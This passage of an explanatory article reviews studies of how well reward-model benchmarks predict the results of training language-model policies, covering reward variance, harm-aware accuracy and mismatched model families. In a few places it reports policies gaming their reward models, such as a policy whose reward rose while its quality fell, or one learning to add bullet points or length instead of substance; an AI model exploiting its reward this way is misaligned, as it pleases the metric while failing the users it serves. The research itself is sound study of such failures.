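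Like Malik and colleagues, they had to match the generator to the difficulty of the test, because otherwise the responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. They mixed only small generators, because with large ones the reward models tended to favor one in particular. They did not test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable, so their results support the lists only for best-of-N sampling.

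### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues trained the policies for their Chatbot Arena vote with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine reward models scored them. Each training pair used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model, so the policies differed only because of the reward models' scores.

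In the vote, the best policy had an Arena score of 1216, the worst had 1172, and the original model had 1178. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so four of the nine reward models gave no detectable improvement over the original model.

Several of the researchers had also helped build the Athene reward models, which came first and second. The votes were blind, but the result also depends on which nine reward models the researchers tested.

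Of the measures that Frick and colleagues compared, plain pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores best. Other measures were less useful:

- Each reward model's scores also imply a ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the responses. How well that ranking agreed with the human one had almost no correlation with the Arena scores.
- On questions with checkable answers, pairwise accuracy and a related measure of how well the scores separate right from wrong answers did better than the numbers taken from best-of-K curves. Mathematics was the most predictive subject.
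- RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the Arena scores. All nine reward models were popular and did well on RewardBench, so there was little room for a positive one.

The best-of-K measures predicted results surprisingly poorly, given that the chosen response in each training pair was the reward model's top pick out of 16. But the rejected response could come from any rank, so training also depended on how the reward model ordered ordinary responses. The researchers suggest that the best-of-K measures may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

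Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results better when they compared the reward models by their low scores across types of prompt instead of by the mean, with the correlation rising to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. This supports reporting scores by subset, whatever the value of k.

The study's headline correlation is 0.77, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The study also compared 12 measures in 12 domains, so the best measure probably did well partly by luck.

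### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as on their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how much this can matter.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, whose true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. Two reward models score them as follows.

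| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Less accurate but spread out | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 of 6 | 0.0875 |

Both reward models put A first, so both would pass a four-response test item and choose the right response in best-of-4 sampling. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the policy's average. Response A is 0.45 above the average under the spread-out reward model but only 0.015 above it under the flat one, so training with the flat model increases A's probability much less.

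Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²]

where y and y′ are responses that the policy writes. They prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), averaged over prompts. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 700, so the minimum time is about nine times as long for the flat reward model.

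Multiplying the flat model's scores by 30 would solve the problem in this example, and developers often rescale rewards for this reason. Rescaling helps less when a reward model gives extreme scores to responses the policy rarely writes and nearly equal scores to common ones. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close its scores are.

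The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the reward models tested was perfectly accurate but flat, because it squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of training epochs (passes through the prompts), one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

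After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately flat one, so they don't show that accuracy usually hurts. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy matters more as training continues.

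A test that only ranks responses cannot detect low reward variance, however many responses it compares, because shrinking the gaps between scores does not change their order. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does use the size of these gaps, but only for fixed answers to its own prompts. To measure reward variance, a developer has to score new responses from the policy they plan to train.

This might explain why the mismatched reward models did so badly with PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments. But Malik and colleagues do not report reward variance for these models, and a policy that learned to exploit the models' mistakes could have produced the same results.

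### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same Princeton team, tested strict accuracy directly. The team used 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They measured strict accuracy mainly on prompts from the training set, treating another reward model's scores as the true rewards. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were negative, and choosing the reward model with the highest score gave up much of the possible improvement.

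This agrees with the poor PPO results for mismatched reward models. A reward model built on one of the three families could match at most two of the four policies, so at least half of the combinations paired models from different families. The study doesn't show that RewardBench 2 would predict results poorly when the reward model and policy share a base model.

Shang and colleagues argue that some of a reward model's ranking mistakes are harmless and others even help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one, training on the true rewards makes the mediocre response dominate at first, and the policy can keep favoring it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns to write the best response sooner.

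They turned part of this idea into a new scoring rule, harm-aware accuracy. A reward model passes an item if every rejected response scores below the chosen response or below the policy's average reward on that prompt. In the made-up scores for the triangle question, the correct response got 2.1 and the highest-scoring wrong one got 2.6. If the policy's responses average 3.0, the reward model passes, because training would push the policy away from a response that scores 2.6. If they average 2.0, it fails, because 2.6 is above both that average and the correct response's score.

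Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than strict accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Under the rule, the same mistake on the same four responses can matter for one policy and not for another. A fixed benchmark with a single leaderboard can't reflect this difference.

### Similar scores, different policies

Two reward models can also get similar scores for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on responses from RewardBench 2 arranged as pairs. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%, and they were also within one point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward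 rose.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations. When RRM-32B picked the right response from RewardBench 2, its reasons failed the check 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

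More wrong answers might expose this kind of mistake if some of them also had bullet points, but not if all three were unsympathetic replies in plain paragraphs. Lai and colleagues tested only pairs, so we don't know whether the four-response format would have separated the two reward models. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which may have helped it.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary reward models, comparing models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters in the same training recipe. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model mainly made the policy's answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest model. The choice of reward model changed coding results by less than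 one percentage point, but on a mathematics competition, the policy trained with the largest model scored about three points higher than the one trained with the smallest.

Scores may predict results better when the test material matches the reward model's intended use. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Each item has only one rejected answer, so the improvement did not require more rejected answers. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the test designs that best predicted best-of-N results differed from those that best predicted PPO results, which is another reason to match the test to the use.
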